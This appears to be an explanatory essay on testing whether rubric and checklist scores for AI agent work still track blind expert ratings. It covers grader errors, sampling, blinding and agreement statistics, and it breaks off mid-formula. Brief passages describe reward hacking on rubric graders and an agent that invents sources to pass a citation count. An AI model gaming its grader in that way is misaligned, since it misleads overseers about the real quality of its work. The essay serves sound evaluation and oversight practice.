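# Measuring whether acceptance criteria still predict expert-judged quality in AI agent work

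## What does it mean for a criterion to predict quality, and how can it stop?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision and returns a finished piece of work, such as a patched program, a legal memo or a report. Whoever delegated the task then has to accept or reject the result. Judging it as carefully as an expert would can take as much effort as doing the work, so people write down conditions beforehand and check only those. An acceptance criterion is one of these conditions, or a score built from several, used to decide whether to accept the work. Examples include test suites for software and checklists for documents.

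Suppose a heat pump maker considering the Polish market asks an agent for a market report. A manager writes a ten-item checklist. The report must estimate the size of the market, forecast five years of growth, name the five largest competitors, give a price range, summarise the subsidy rules, describe the sales channels, cite a source for every figure, list the main risks, open with a one-page summary and end with a recommendation. Each item is worth one point, and the manager accepts any report that scores at least 80%.

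This checklist is a rubric: a list of separately checked, usually weighted criteria whose results go into one score. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the report meets an item. If item i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the grader passes it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call this item-by-item scoring analytic in *Autorubric*, a software framework for such grading. They contrast it with holistic scoring, where the grader gives one overall mark. From here on, a holistic judgment means one overall verdict on an output from someone who has not scored a list of criteria.

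Expert-judged quality is qualified practitioners' rating of how well an output serves its purpose. In this example, the practitioners might be analysts who have advised heating companies on new markets. Their rating is blind if they don't know who or what wrote the report or its checklist score. The checklist is useful only while high scores go with high expert-judged quality. Decoupling is a weakening or reversal of that relation. Because experts are slow and expensive, many studies replace them with a reference judge, which is a stronger model or a panel of models. Those studies measure agreement with other models, which may differ from agreement with experts.

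### Three sources of error

The simplest error is a grading mistake, such as passing a report that names three competitors when the criterion requires five. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a grader model credited a criterion that all three models on a reference panel rejected. In 36% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29% it matched too loosely, for instance on the general topic. A grader would make this last error if it gave the point for Polish subsidy rules to a paragraph about European subsidies.

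A perfect grader doesn't help if the list omits something that matters. None of the ten items requires the market estimate to be correct, or the recommendation to follow from the figures. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of faults in medical benchmarks, defines this fault as the absence of a checkable requirement that the task implies. A more careful manager would have caught both omissions, but others are harder to catch. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways for practising lawyers to grade legal work, suggests that experienced lawyers recognise analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment but struggle to itemise them in advance. People and models also tend to list what an answer should contain, which is easier than listing every way it could mislead. When Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 rubric items, about 90%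 of the weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to checks that a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent.

The last error is in how the item scores are combined. Suppose the manager notices the gap and adds an eleventh item requiring the market estimate to be within 20% of the best available figure. A report whose estimate is wrong by a factor of five but that meets every other item scores 10/11, or 91%. Doubling the new item's weight only lowers this to 10/12, or 83%, and the manager still accepts a report that could ruin the investment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term compensation for this effect, in which points from easy items make up for those lost on the important one. In the paper's test, researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had a grader model score them again under an ordinary weighted sum. Naming an extra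 medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, roughly as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 human-written rubrics from two agent benchmarks. It calculated how much of the score an answer could keep after failing only the lowest-weighted core criterion in each rubric. The mean was 95%. An answer that fails one of twenty equally weighted criteria also keeps 95%, so the figure partly reflects long rubrics. The more worrying result is that 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison tended to put more weight on the less essential criteria. Five "expert" personas generated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, so this result also depends on a reference judge.

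A common remedy is to take essential items out of the sum. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, has "gates", which carry no weight but set the score to zero when a change fails them, and "blockers", which cap the score, for example at 0.60. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar rule that sets the score to zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. For the heat pump report, the accuracy of the market estimate should be a gate. Another remedy is to bundle related items so that an answer must meet all of them to earn anything. If a model grades the bundle as a whole, this probably replaces one error with another, because the most common grader error Mahmoud and colleagues found was passing an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. Grading the items separately and combining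 the verdicts with a program avoids that error.

### What agreement between graders leaves open

Agreement between graders, which people often cite in defense of a rubric, shows that the wording is clear enough to apply but not that the score predicts quality. Two graders can pass the same nine items and fail the same tenth even if the rubric omits something important or lets nine minor passes outweigh one serious failure. Both would give the same 91% to the report with the ruinous market estimate. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, which is reproducibility, from validity, which is whether the score supports the use people make of it. Aich and colleagues note that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a grader matched the panel on 92% of single medical criteria, but models judging without the rubric still preferred the answers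 from before training on that grader's scores.

High agreement on single items is evidence only about the grader's error, and even that evidence is inconclusive, because graders can share a mistake. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took five model judges from three companies, found the rubric clauses on which they disagreed most, and had one of the five rewrite those clauses. On 320 news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Ruling out grader error requires having experts apply the same items to some of the same outputs.

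### Three things "predicts quality" can mean

Suppose now that the checklist score does correlate with expert ratings. What the manager may do with it depends on which correlation somebody measured. Take m agents that each attempt n tasks, with checklist scores X and expert ratings Y. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out two standard calculations. One correlates X with Y across the m outputs for a single task and then averages over tasks:

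(1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

The other averages each agent's scores over all tasks first and then correlates the m averages:

C(X̄, Ȳ)

The first calculation shows whether the score ranks outputs for the same task by quality. The manager needs this to choose which of the agent's four drafts of the heat pump report should go to the board. A correlation pooled over many tasks can badly overstate how well the score ranks outputs within one task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The overall correlation between a model judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47, but within a prompt it was 0.27, and choosing by score captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. Much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing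 between answers to the same prompt. Accepting or rejecting a single draft also requires the 80% bar to be set at the right level. The relevant measure for that is the false acceptance rate, the share of passing outputs that experts would reject.

The second calculation shows whether the score ranks agents correctly, which a company needs to know when choosing one to buy. Ranking agents is usually easier than judging single outputs, because errors that vary between outputs cancel out when scores are averaged. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, a model judge's scores correlated with human judgments at above 0.95 across systems in most conditions, but at around 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers. A buyer could use the judge's scores to choose a system and still have little idea which of its answers to trust.

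Neither calculation shows whether raising the score also raises quality. Anyone who plans to apply optimisation pressure, meaning selection, prompting or training that pushes outputs towards higher scores, needs to know this. Suppose three agents write reports with true quality 50, 60 and 70, and checklist padding adds 5 points to each, giving scores of 55, 65 and 75. The scores rank the agents correctly. Someone then tunes the weakest agent on the checklist. Its padding grows to 25 points and its quality falls to 45, so its score rises by 15 points to 70 and it now outscores the second-best agent. Nobody could have predicted this from the original ranking, however strong the correlation, and detecting it requires expert ratings from before and after the tuning.

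### Why a link found in human work may not carry over

Many checklists are based on ones that organisations wrote for their own staff, which may have worked well there. A junior analyst who cites forty sources in a report on the Polish market has probably read a good number of them. The manager wanted the citations as evidence of that reading, which made the report better. An agent may be able to produce forty citations without reading the sources. A grader can still apply the citation requirement as accurately as before, but meeting it no longer shows that anyone did the reading.

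Something similar has happened in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com matched the job post, and used click data to time how long workers spent on them. Before language models became widely used, a well-tailored proposal reflected effort, and effort predicted successful completion of the job. Employers valued one standard deviation of extra tailoring as much as a $26 discount. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers they hired, and in proposals written with the platform's AI tool, effort and tailoring were negatively correlated. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool was introduced, though callbacks reflect what employers believed and are weak evidence about the quality of the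 work.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but that this correlation reversed in papers that showed signs of AI help. Reviewers' scores at a large machine learning conference followed the same pattern. The data are observational and end in June 2024. Like the Freelancer.com data, they concern people who used AI to write, so both datasets support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is when an agent does the whole task.

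Some criteria should lose more of their predictive value than others. A report whose regional sales figures add up to the national total is better in that respect whoever or whatever wrote it. The criteria at risk are those, such as the number of citations, that were useful because of what a person normally had to do to meet them.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

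| Form | What happens | In the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors in the score's favour | The top scorer of fifty drafts is partly the one the grader treated most leniently |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie where the old relation no longer holds | Reports improve up to thirty sources; one with four hundred is unreadable |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses quality | Well-informed reports run long, so the manager demands length and gets padding |
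| Adversarial | An agent with a goal of its own acts on the score | The agent invents sources because it gains from passing and the grader only counts them |

The regressional form occurs with any imperfect measure and is fairly mild. In the simplest model, the score is quality plus random error. If quality averages 60 and error averages zero, each with a standard deviation of 10, then a report that scores 80 has an expected quality of 70. The highest-scoring report still has the highest expected quality. So if top-scoring reports fall short of their scores, that is expected from a noisy criterion and isn't by itself a sign of decoupling.

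That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. A checklist that occasionally gives a terrible report full marks is more dangerous under heavy selection than one that is always slightly off.

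Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms, so a manager who only picks the best of fifty drafts faces both. The causal form requires an intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. If so, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better.

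The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims, and the person who delegates the work can create those aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who offers an incentive, which adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent then influences the metric in a way the regulator had not considered. Training an AI agent on its checklist score closely fits that description. The 2022 paper on overoptimisation did not study the adversarial form because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

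## How should blind expert ratings be collected and paired with criterion scores?

To check a criterion, you need a set of outputs, each scored by the criterion and by an expert who doesn't know the criterion's score. Most of the work is in preventing two problems that statistics can't fix later: one score influencing the other, and choosing outputs in a way that predetermines the result.

### Choosing what the experts will see

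The manager should first write down which decision the criterion will support, because that determines which outputs need ratings. To learn whether the checklist can pick the best of four drafts of the heat pump report, the manager needs expert ratings of several drafts of the same report. To learn whether a report that scores 80% is safe to accept, the manager needs ratings of many different reports, with scores above and below 80%. To learn whether the checklist can pick the better of two agents, the manager needs ratings of both agents' work on the same tasks. Choosing the decision in advance also stops the manager from trying all three comparisons and keeping the one that makes the checklist look best.

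Next, the manager freezes the criterion's wording, weights and 80% bar and, if a model does the grading, the model version and prompt. Every output should be scored with the frozen version before any expert rates it. Otherwise, it is very tempting to reword an item after experts dislike a report it passed, and a checklist adjusted to fit fifty ratings will match those fifty better than it matches the next fifty. If the ratings show that the checklist needs changing, the revised version should be tested on new outputs.

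The sample should cover the whole score range, including reports that the checklist rejected. People usually send experts only the accepted reports, since those are the ones they use. Experts then never see the good reports that the checklist rejected. The scores also vary little, so a checklist that separates reports scoring 30% from those scoring 90% well can look useless when every report in the sample scored between 80% and 100%.

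The manager should select outputs for expert rating at random, with a known chance of selection for each. If rejections are rare, the manager can oversample them and then weight each output by one over its chance of selection. Suppose the checklist accepted 360 reports and rejected 40, and experts rate 40 from each group. They approve 32 of the accepted reports and 10 of the rejected ones. The raw approval rate is 42 out of 80, or 53%. But experts rated only one in nine accepted reports and every rejected one, so each accepted report in the sample gets a weight of nine. The estimated approval rate for all 400 is then (32 × 9 + 10) / 400, or about 75%.

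Reports of expert ratings should state how responses were sampled and how many lacked usable grades. *DynamicDx* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis from video, drew 100 responses uniformly at random with a fixed seed and disclosed that four lacked usable paired grades, leaving 96. Results from a random sample should also be reported separately from results on specially chosen cases, because combining them can change the agreement rate. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of text retrieval, two people graded a shuffled packet of 125 requests. They agreed on 92.7% of definite comparisons in the packet's random sample but on only 85.8% across the whole packet.

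### Hiding origin and score

Neither experts nor a model used as a reference judge should know who or what made an output, since the label alone can change the rating. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people and 13 models judged passages by Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped ones. The same feature counted for or against a passage depending on its supposed author. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's texts and showed a bias of 25.8 percentage points. The effect may well be smaller for professional work such as a market forecast, which is less a matter of taste than literary style is. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found a similar effect with research papers that were identical except for a statement about AI use. Every AI reviewer gave a lower rating when the statement said that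 AI had done all the work, but there was no evidence of a penalty when AI had only assisted.

Blinding the experts requires removing file names, metadata and any mention of the model's name, and putting all the reports into one template. Style can also reveal the source, but removing it would alter the work. An easy check is to ask the experts, after rating, to guess which outputs came from an agent. If they guess much better than chance, the study wasn't really blind, and its write-up should disclose this.

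Each expert should rate the outputs in a separate random order. Experts get tired and may become stricter or more lenient as they rate, and a mediocre report looks better just after a terrible one. If one agent's reports all come first, these effects can look like a difference between agents. Side-by-side comparisons should also randomize which output appears on the left. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which reviews research on model judges, lists a preference for a given position among their known biases.

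The step that people most often get wrong, I suspect because it feels inefficient, is the order of questions.

Experts should give their overall judgment before they see any rubric or score, because a rubric steers their attention. An expert who would have rejected the heat pump report for its wrong market estimate may instead spend the hour counting competitors, and the rating would then partly reflect the checklist it is meant to test.

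A visible score also pulls the rating towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave model judges details of earlier attempts, including a prior score, and their scores shifted by up to 0.71 standard deviations. On industry data with human labels, similar hints blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the suggested wrong answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers drifted towards a model's suggestions on subjective tasks, but did not establish whether domain experts would do the same.

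*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether experts score work before they see the automated scores. Experts in the study first wrote their own rubrics and scored the work, then reviewed the automated grading. They called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their independent scores correlated with the automated scores at only 0.54, and just 40% were within ten percentage points. Collecting only the endorsements would have made the grader look nearly perfect. Experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, with scores within ten points of each other 46.7% of the time.

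Once the overall ratings are locked, the same experts can apply the rubric item by item. This measures grader error, but it can't replace the overall rating. The human reviewer in *DynamicDx* used the same rubric as the model grader, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rubric has the right criteria.

### Overlap and human-made controls

At least two experts should rate some of the same outputs without conferring. With one expert per output, a weak relation between scores and ratings could come from a bad checklist or an erratic expert, and the manager couldn't tell which from the data. A random subset is enough to estimate how much the experts differ, so the manager needn't pay two experts to rate every output.

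The packet should also contain work by people, with its origin hidden in the same way and scored against the same checklist. Suppose experts reject 40% of the agent's reports that passed. If they also reject 35% of passing reports by experienced analysts, the checklist is too lenient for everyone, or the experts are very strict, and little of the problem is specific to the agent. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, used human-written software patches as this kind of control. Including human work also protects the blinding, because experts who know that the whole packet came from an agent know the origin of every item.

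### Ratings, verdicts or comparisons?

| Format | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating, such as 1 to 5 | How quality rises or falls with the criterion score | Whether two experts mean the same thing by a 3 | One careful reading |
| Accept or reject | The false acceptance rate, and how much good work the criterion rejects | How good or bad an output is beyond the bar | One careful reading |
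| Side-by-side preference | Which of two outputs for the same task is better | Whether either is good enough to use | Two outputs to read for each answer |

The main weakness of absolute ratings is that graders can rank work similarly but give it very different scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked, on 22 shared items worth 100 points in total. Claude Opus 5.5's totals had the highest correlation with the assistants' totals, at 0.74, but were on average 41 points lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash's totals had a correlation of 0.69 and were on average 10 points lower. The models used a slightly modified rubric and had no report from running the code, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a pass mark of 60 would have been much stricter with some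 graders than with others.

Strict and lenient experts can differ in the same way. Tying the scale to actions helps. On the heat pump report, 1 could mean "start again", 3 "usable after an hour of corrections" and 5 "ready for the board". Absolute marks work much better when answers are short and mostly right or wrong. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marked technical exam questions worth about one point each. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that also drops when some markers are stricter than others, was 0.949.

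An accept or reject verdict matches the manager's decision most closely. The question should tie the verdict to a consequence, such as "would you send this to the board under your own name?" However, the verdict doesn't record how bad a rejected report is, so one that barely misses counts the same as one that would ruin the investment.

Experts do not need a shared rating scale to say which of two outputs they prefer, and such preferences suit the choice between drafts. Evaluators can pair these preferences with criterion scores by counting how often experts prefer the higher-scoring output. But a preference is a poor substitute for an acceptance decision, because both outputs may be usable or both may be bad.

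For most acceptance criteria, it makes sense to ask experts for both a verdict and an anchored rating after a single reading, because the reading is the main expense and the second question adds only a few seconds. Side-by-side comparisons are worth their extra cost when the criterion will be used to choose between drafts or agents.

### GDPval as a worked example

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, is built around side-by-side comparisons. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The experiments used a public "gold" subset of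 220 tasks, five per occupation. The paper's main estimate is that a task takes an expert about seven hours.

In OpenAI's evaluation, other experts from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave written reasons. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the verdicts as "better", "as good as" or "worse than". The team ran each of seven models three times per task and had three experts grade each result, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

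A comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes and cost about $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. At $86 per reading, a manager who had experts read 40 reports, 20 of them twice, would pay roughly $5,200. This estimate is probably too low because experienced people charge more than the median, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

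The blinding was incomplete because the team removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, Patwardhan and colleagues add that they did not randomise items and that experts chose how many tasks to do per session, so fatigue or drift could have affected some comparisons more than others.

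To measure agreement, they coded a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. For two experts' grades H₁ and H₂ of the same output, agreement is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite preferences therefore count as 0, and a tie against a preference counts as one half. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The automated figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle, for example because they required internet access.

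Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate raises agreement even if graders can't tell good work from bad. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who ignored the work and picked the model at random one time in eight would agree (1/8)² + (7/8)², or 78%, of the time. If they picked the model half the time, they would agree only 50% of the time. Ties change these numbers somewhat. So higher agreement on weak models is not, by itself, evidence that experts judged them more accurately.

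The paper doesn't use the usual agreement measures that correct for chance because its grades are ordered categories. That isn't a strong reason, since weighted versions of those measures exist for ordered grades, and *DynamicDx* used one.

The automated grader also agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own outputs. A reference judge used to track improving agents may therefore be least reliable on the newest model from its own family. OpenAI recommends expert comparison and doesn't use the automated grader to replace it.

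The expert judgments may not have been fully holistic. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the expert graders used detailed rubrics, and OpenAI wrote that the task writers' rubrics made the grading more consistent. But in the paper, only the automated grader gets rubrics. If the experts saw them too, some of the 65.7% reflects a shared rubric rather than independent agreement about quality.

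The 2026 conference version of GDPval repeats the agreement figures from 2025, but models have improved a great deal on the benchmark since then. The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At such rates chance agreement rises again, this time because graders mostly favour the model, so the 71% agreement figure shouldn't be used as a standard for current systems.

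Later tests with GDPval in their names aren't interchangeable with the original. GDPval-AA v2, from the company Artificial Analysis, compares models with one another on the 220 public tasks and uses human work to anchor the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The evaluator is a model, and *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for office work, prints its instructions for judging version 2.1. A high GDPval-AA rating means that a reference judge preferred the work. OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, but doesn't say who did the grading.

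### Are experts good enough to be the standard?

An obvious objection to all this is that experts who agree 71% of the time are a shaky standard. GDPval contains a direct illustration. The team took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad the losing work was. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was actually better. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, which leaves roughly half who found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. (This is also why a lost comparison shouldn't count as a rejection.)

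How much experts disagree depends heavily on what they judge. In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, human raters agreed on 99.8% of pass or fail verdicts about computed values, required fields and similar facts. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, two experts agreed on 79.6% of verdicts about rubric criteria. People should still judge more than checkable facts, because much of what makes a market report good or bad is what experts disagree about.

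More raters help with this kind of noise. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the answer with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. On the same assumptions, an automated grader that agrees with single experts 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement then corresponds to eight points in accuracy, so "within 5%" of human agreement flatters the grader a little.

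The rate at which experts agree with each other is usually called the expert ceiling, although a grader can exceed it. Studies should always report this rate, since a grader that agrees with experts 66% of the time is close to it if experts reach 71%, but far below it if they reach 99%. The same calculation shows that a perfect grader would agree 82% of the time with experts who reach 71%, because it would add no errors of its own. The model judge in the *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other, so it is about as consistent with an expert as another expert is.

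Adding raters doesn't correct an error they all share, and polished presentation could cause one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) argues that neat formatting and strong visuals can win points on GDPval even when the content is no better, and notes that Claude Opus 4.1 did far worse than humans on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that text tasks come from different occupations, so the comparison isn't clean. They also found that a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting, raised its win rate by five points. The prompt also asked for checks against the instructions, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

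Experts are sometimes right to let formatting affect their ratings. A board can't use slides with text running off the page, so an expert who marks them down is judging quality correctly. But good formatting can also make experts trust the figures more than they should. To check for this, the manager could give some experts the designed report and others the same content in a plain template, and compare their ratings.

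Hidden faults are the most serious part of the objection. When GDPval sorted the experts' written reasons, factual errors appeared in only 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, compared with 5.1% for broken formatting. These reasons include only errors the experts noticed. Graders can see broken formatting at once, but they find a wrong market estimate only by recalculating it, so the low rate of factual errors may partly reflect how seldom they did that.

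An inspection protocol makes such checks routine. For the heat pump report, it could require the expert to open every file, rebuild the market estimate from its sources, and trace five citations drawn at random. Some of the judge's instructions in *WorkFactory* are useful for people too: inspect each submission separately before comparing them, treat corrupt or missing files as real failures, and give specific evidence for each decisive point. The protocol should specify where to look but let the expert decide how much each finding matters, or it becomes a second rubric. A sensible compromise is to record one overall judgment after a normal reading and another after the inspection, since the difference shows how many faults normal reading misses.

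Experts also need enough time to do this, since rebuilding a market estimate takes more than ten minutes. It is therefore better to pay them by the hour than by the report, and to log how long each rating takes.

Ratings can be unreliable because the raters lack expertise. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* describes how the hedge fund Bridgewater and the startup Thinking Machines Lab first paid outside contractors to label financial documents, and many of the labels were wrong. The two companies then trained a model on those labels, had it relabel the same documents, and sent only the disagreements to professional investors. This saves a lot of expert time, but the investors never see documents that the contractors and the model mislabeled in the same way.

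If a third expert adjudicates only the cases where the first two disagreed, mistakes the first two share go uncorrected. The third expert should therefore also rate a random sample of the cases where they agreed, and shouldn't see the criterion score for any case. The original ratings must stay on file, because agreement computed after the experts discuss their differences would measure how well they negotiated. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, the two graders settled their differences afterwards, but the agreement figures use their independent first grades.

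## Which statistics show whether the criterion still predicts quality?

If every output in the sample has a criterion score and a blind rating, a reasonable start is to compute the correlation between them and compare it with last year's. However, the correlation can fall even when the criterion works as well as ever, and it can stay high even when the pass mark has become far too easy. A few other statistics from the same data distinguish these cases.

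### Correlation, pairwise accuracy and agreement

Suppose five heat pump reports have checklist scores x of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and an expert gives them ratings y of 30, 50, 40, 70 and 60 out of 100. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

For these reports, r is 800/1000, or 0.80. A value of 1 means the points all lie on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and a negative value means higher-scoring reports tend to be worse.

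Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the values, and here it also comes to 0.80. It reaches 1 whenever scores and ratings put the reports in the same order, even if the relation is curved, so it is the better choice when the manager only needs the order.

Pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to a board. It is the share of report pairs in which the report with the higher score also has the higher rating. The five reports form ten pairs, and the checklist orders eight of them correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Random guessing would average 50%. Kendall's tau (τ) is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total, which gives 0.60. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.25 is the same result as a pairwise accuracy of 62.5%, although it looks much worse.

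Pairwise agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked research reports by six AI systems and could call ties. When it counted as disagreement for one expert to call a tie and the other to state a preference, two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. Under a more lenient rule, they agreed on 82.9%. The paper describes that rule as half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would only raise agreement to 77.5%, so the rule was probably more generous. Allowing ties also changes the level of agreement expected by chance, so a pairwise figure means little without its tie rule.

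When grader and expert both give verdicts, such as met or not met, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them says "met". Kappa corrects for the effect that raised GDPval's agreement figures on weak models. For ordered grades, a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, which can matter a lot. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a model grader exactly matched the reference grade on 38% to 58% of conversations, depending on the criterion, but came within one level on 85% to 93%.

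None of the correlations measure agreement in this sense, so a model could mark student projects far lower than the teaching assistants did and still correlate well with them. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

### A good ranking of agents, a useless ranking of drafts

Correlating the agents' averages and correlating the outputs within each task can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same checklist predicts quality. In the invented data below, three agents each write four reports. Each cell shows the checklist score, then an expert rating from 1 to 5.

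| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Correlation within the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 60, 4 | 70, 2 | 80, 3 | −0.5 |
| Spain | 80, 2 | 60, 3 | 70, 4 | −0.5 |
| Italy | 60, 2 | 70, 4 | 80, 3 | +0.5 |
| Norway | 60, 2 | 80, 3 | 70, 4 | +0.5 |
| Average | 65, 2.5 | 70, 3.0 | 75, 3.5 | 0.0 |

The correlation across the agents' averages is 1.00. A company that bought the agent with the best average score would get the best agent. But a manager who picked the highest-scoring report for each country would end up with an average rating of 2.75, slightly worse than the 3.0 expected from drawing lots. The errors in single scores cancel over four tasks and leave the differences between agents, which are small compared with those errors. (Three agents are also very few. A criterion that knew nothing would put them in the right order one time in six.)

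*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, is a similar case. Three experts per task rated reports by four agents on 50 tasks. In the benchmark's grading method, a model scores each report against weighted criteria and a reference report. Across the four agents, this method's scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.989 for a plain prompt asking a model for a score. These figures hide a larger difference within tasks, where the average correlation was 0.60 for the benchmark's method and 0.40 for the plain prompt.

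Even the within-task figures look somewhat better than they should, because they exclude 13 tasks on which the experts' ratings were too inconsistent (the intraclass correlation was negative). Dropping them is defensible when testing a grader, but the manager can't drop the reports that experts would disagree about.

Hwang and colleagues found a tau of 0.40 across systems and 0.25 for single comparisons. Removing one of the six systems, Elicit, whose reports they had reformatted for the study, raised the tau across systems to 0.70. Because one system can change the statistic that much, a change from one year to the next may only reflect which agents were compared.

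### Statistics for a pass mark

To accept or reject single reports, the manager needs to know what happens on either side of the 80% bar. The example from the previous section has the necessary numbers. The checklist accepted 360 reports and rejected 40, and experts approved 80% of their sample from the accepted group and 25% of the rejected group. With T for the pass mark, the false acceptance rate is

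P(expert rejects | score ≥ T) = 20%

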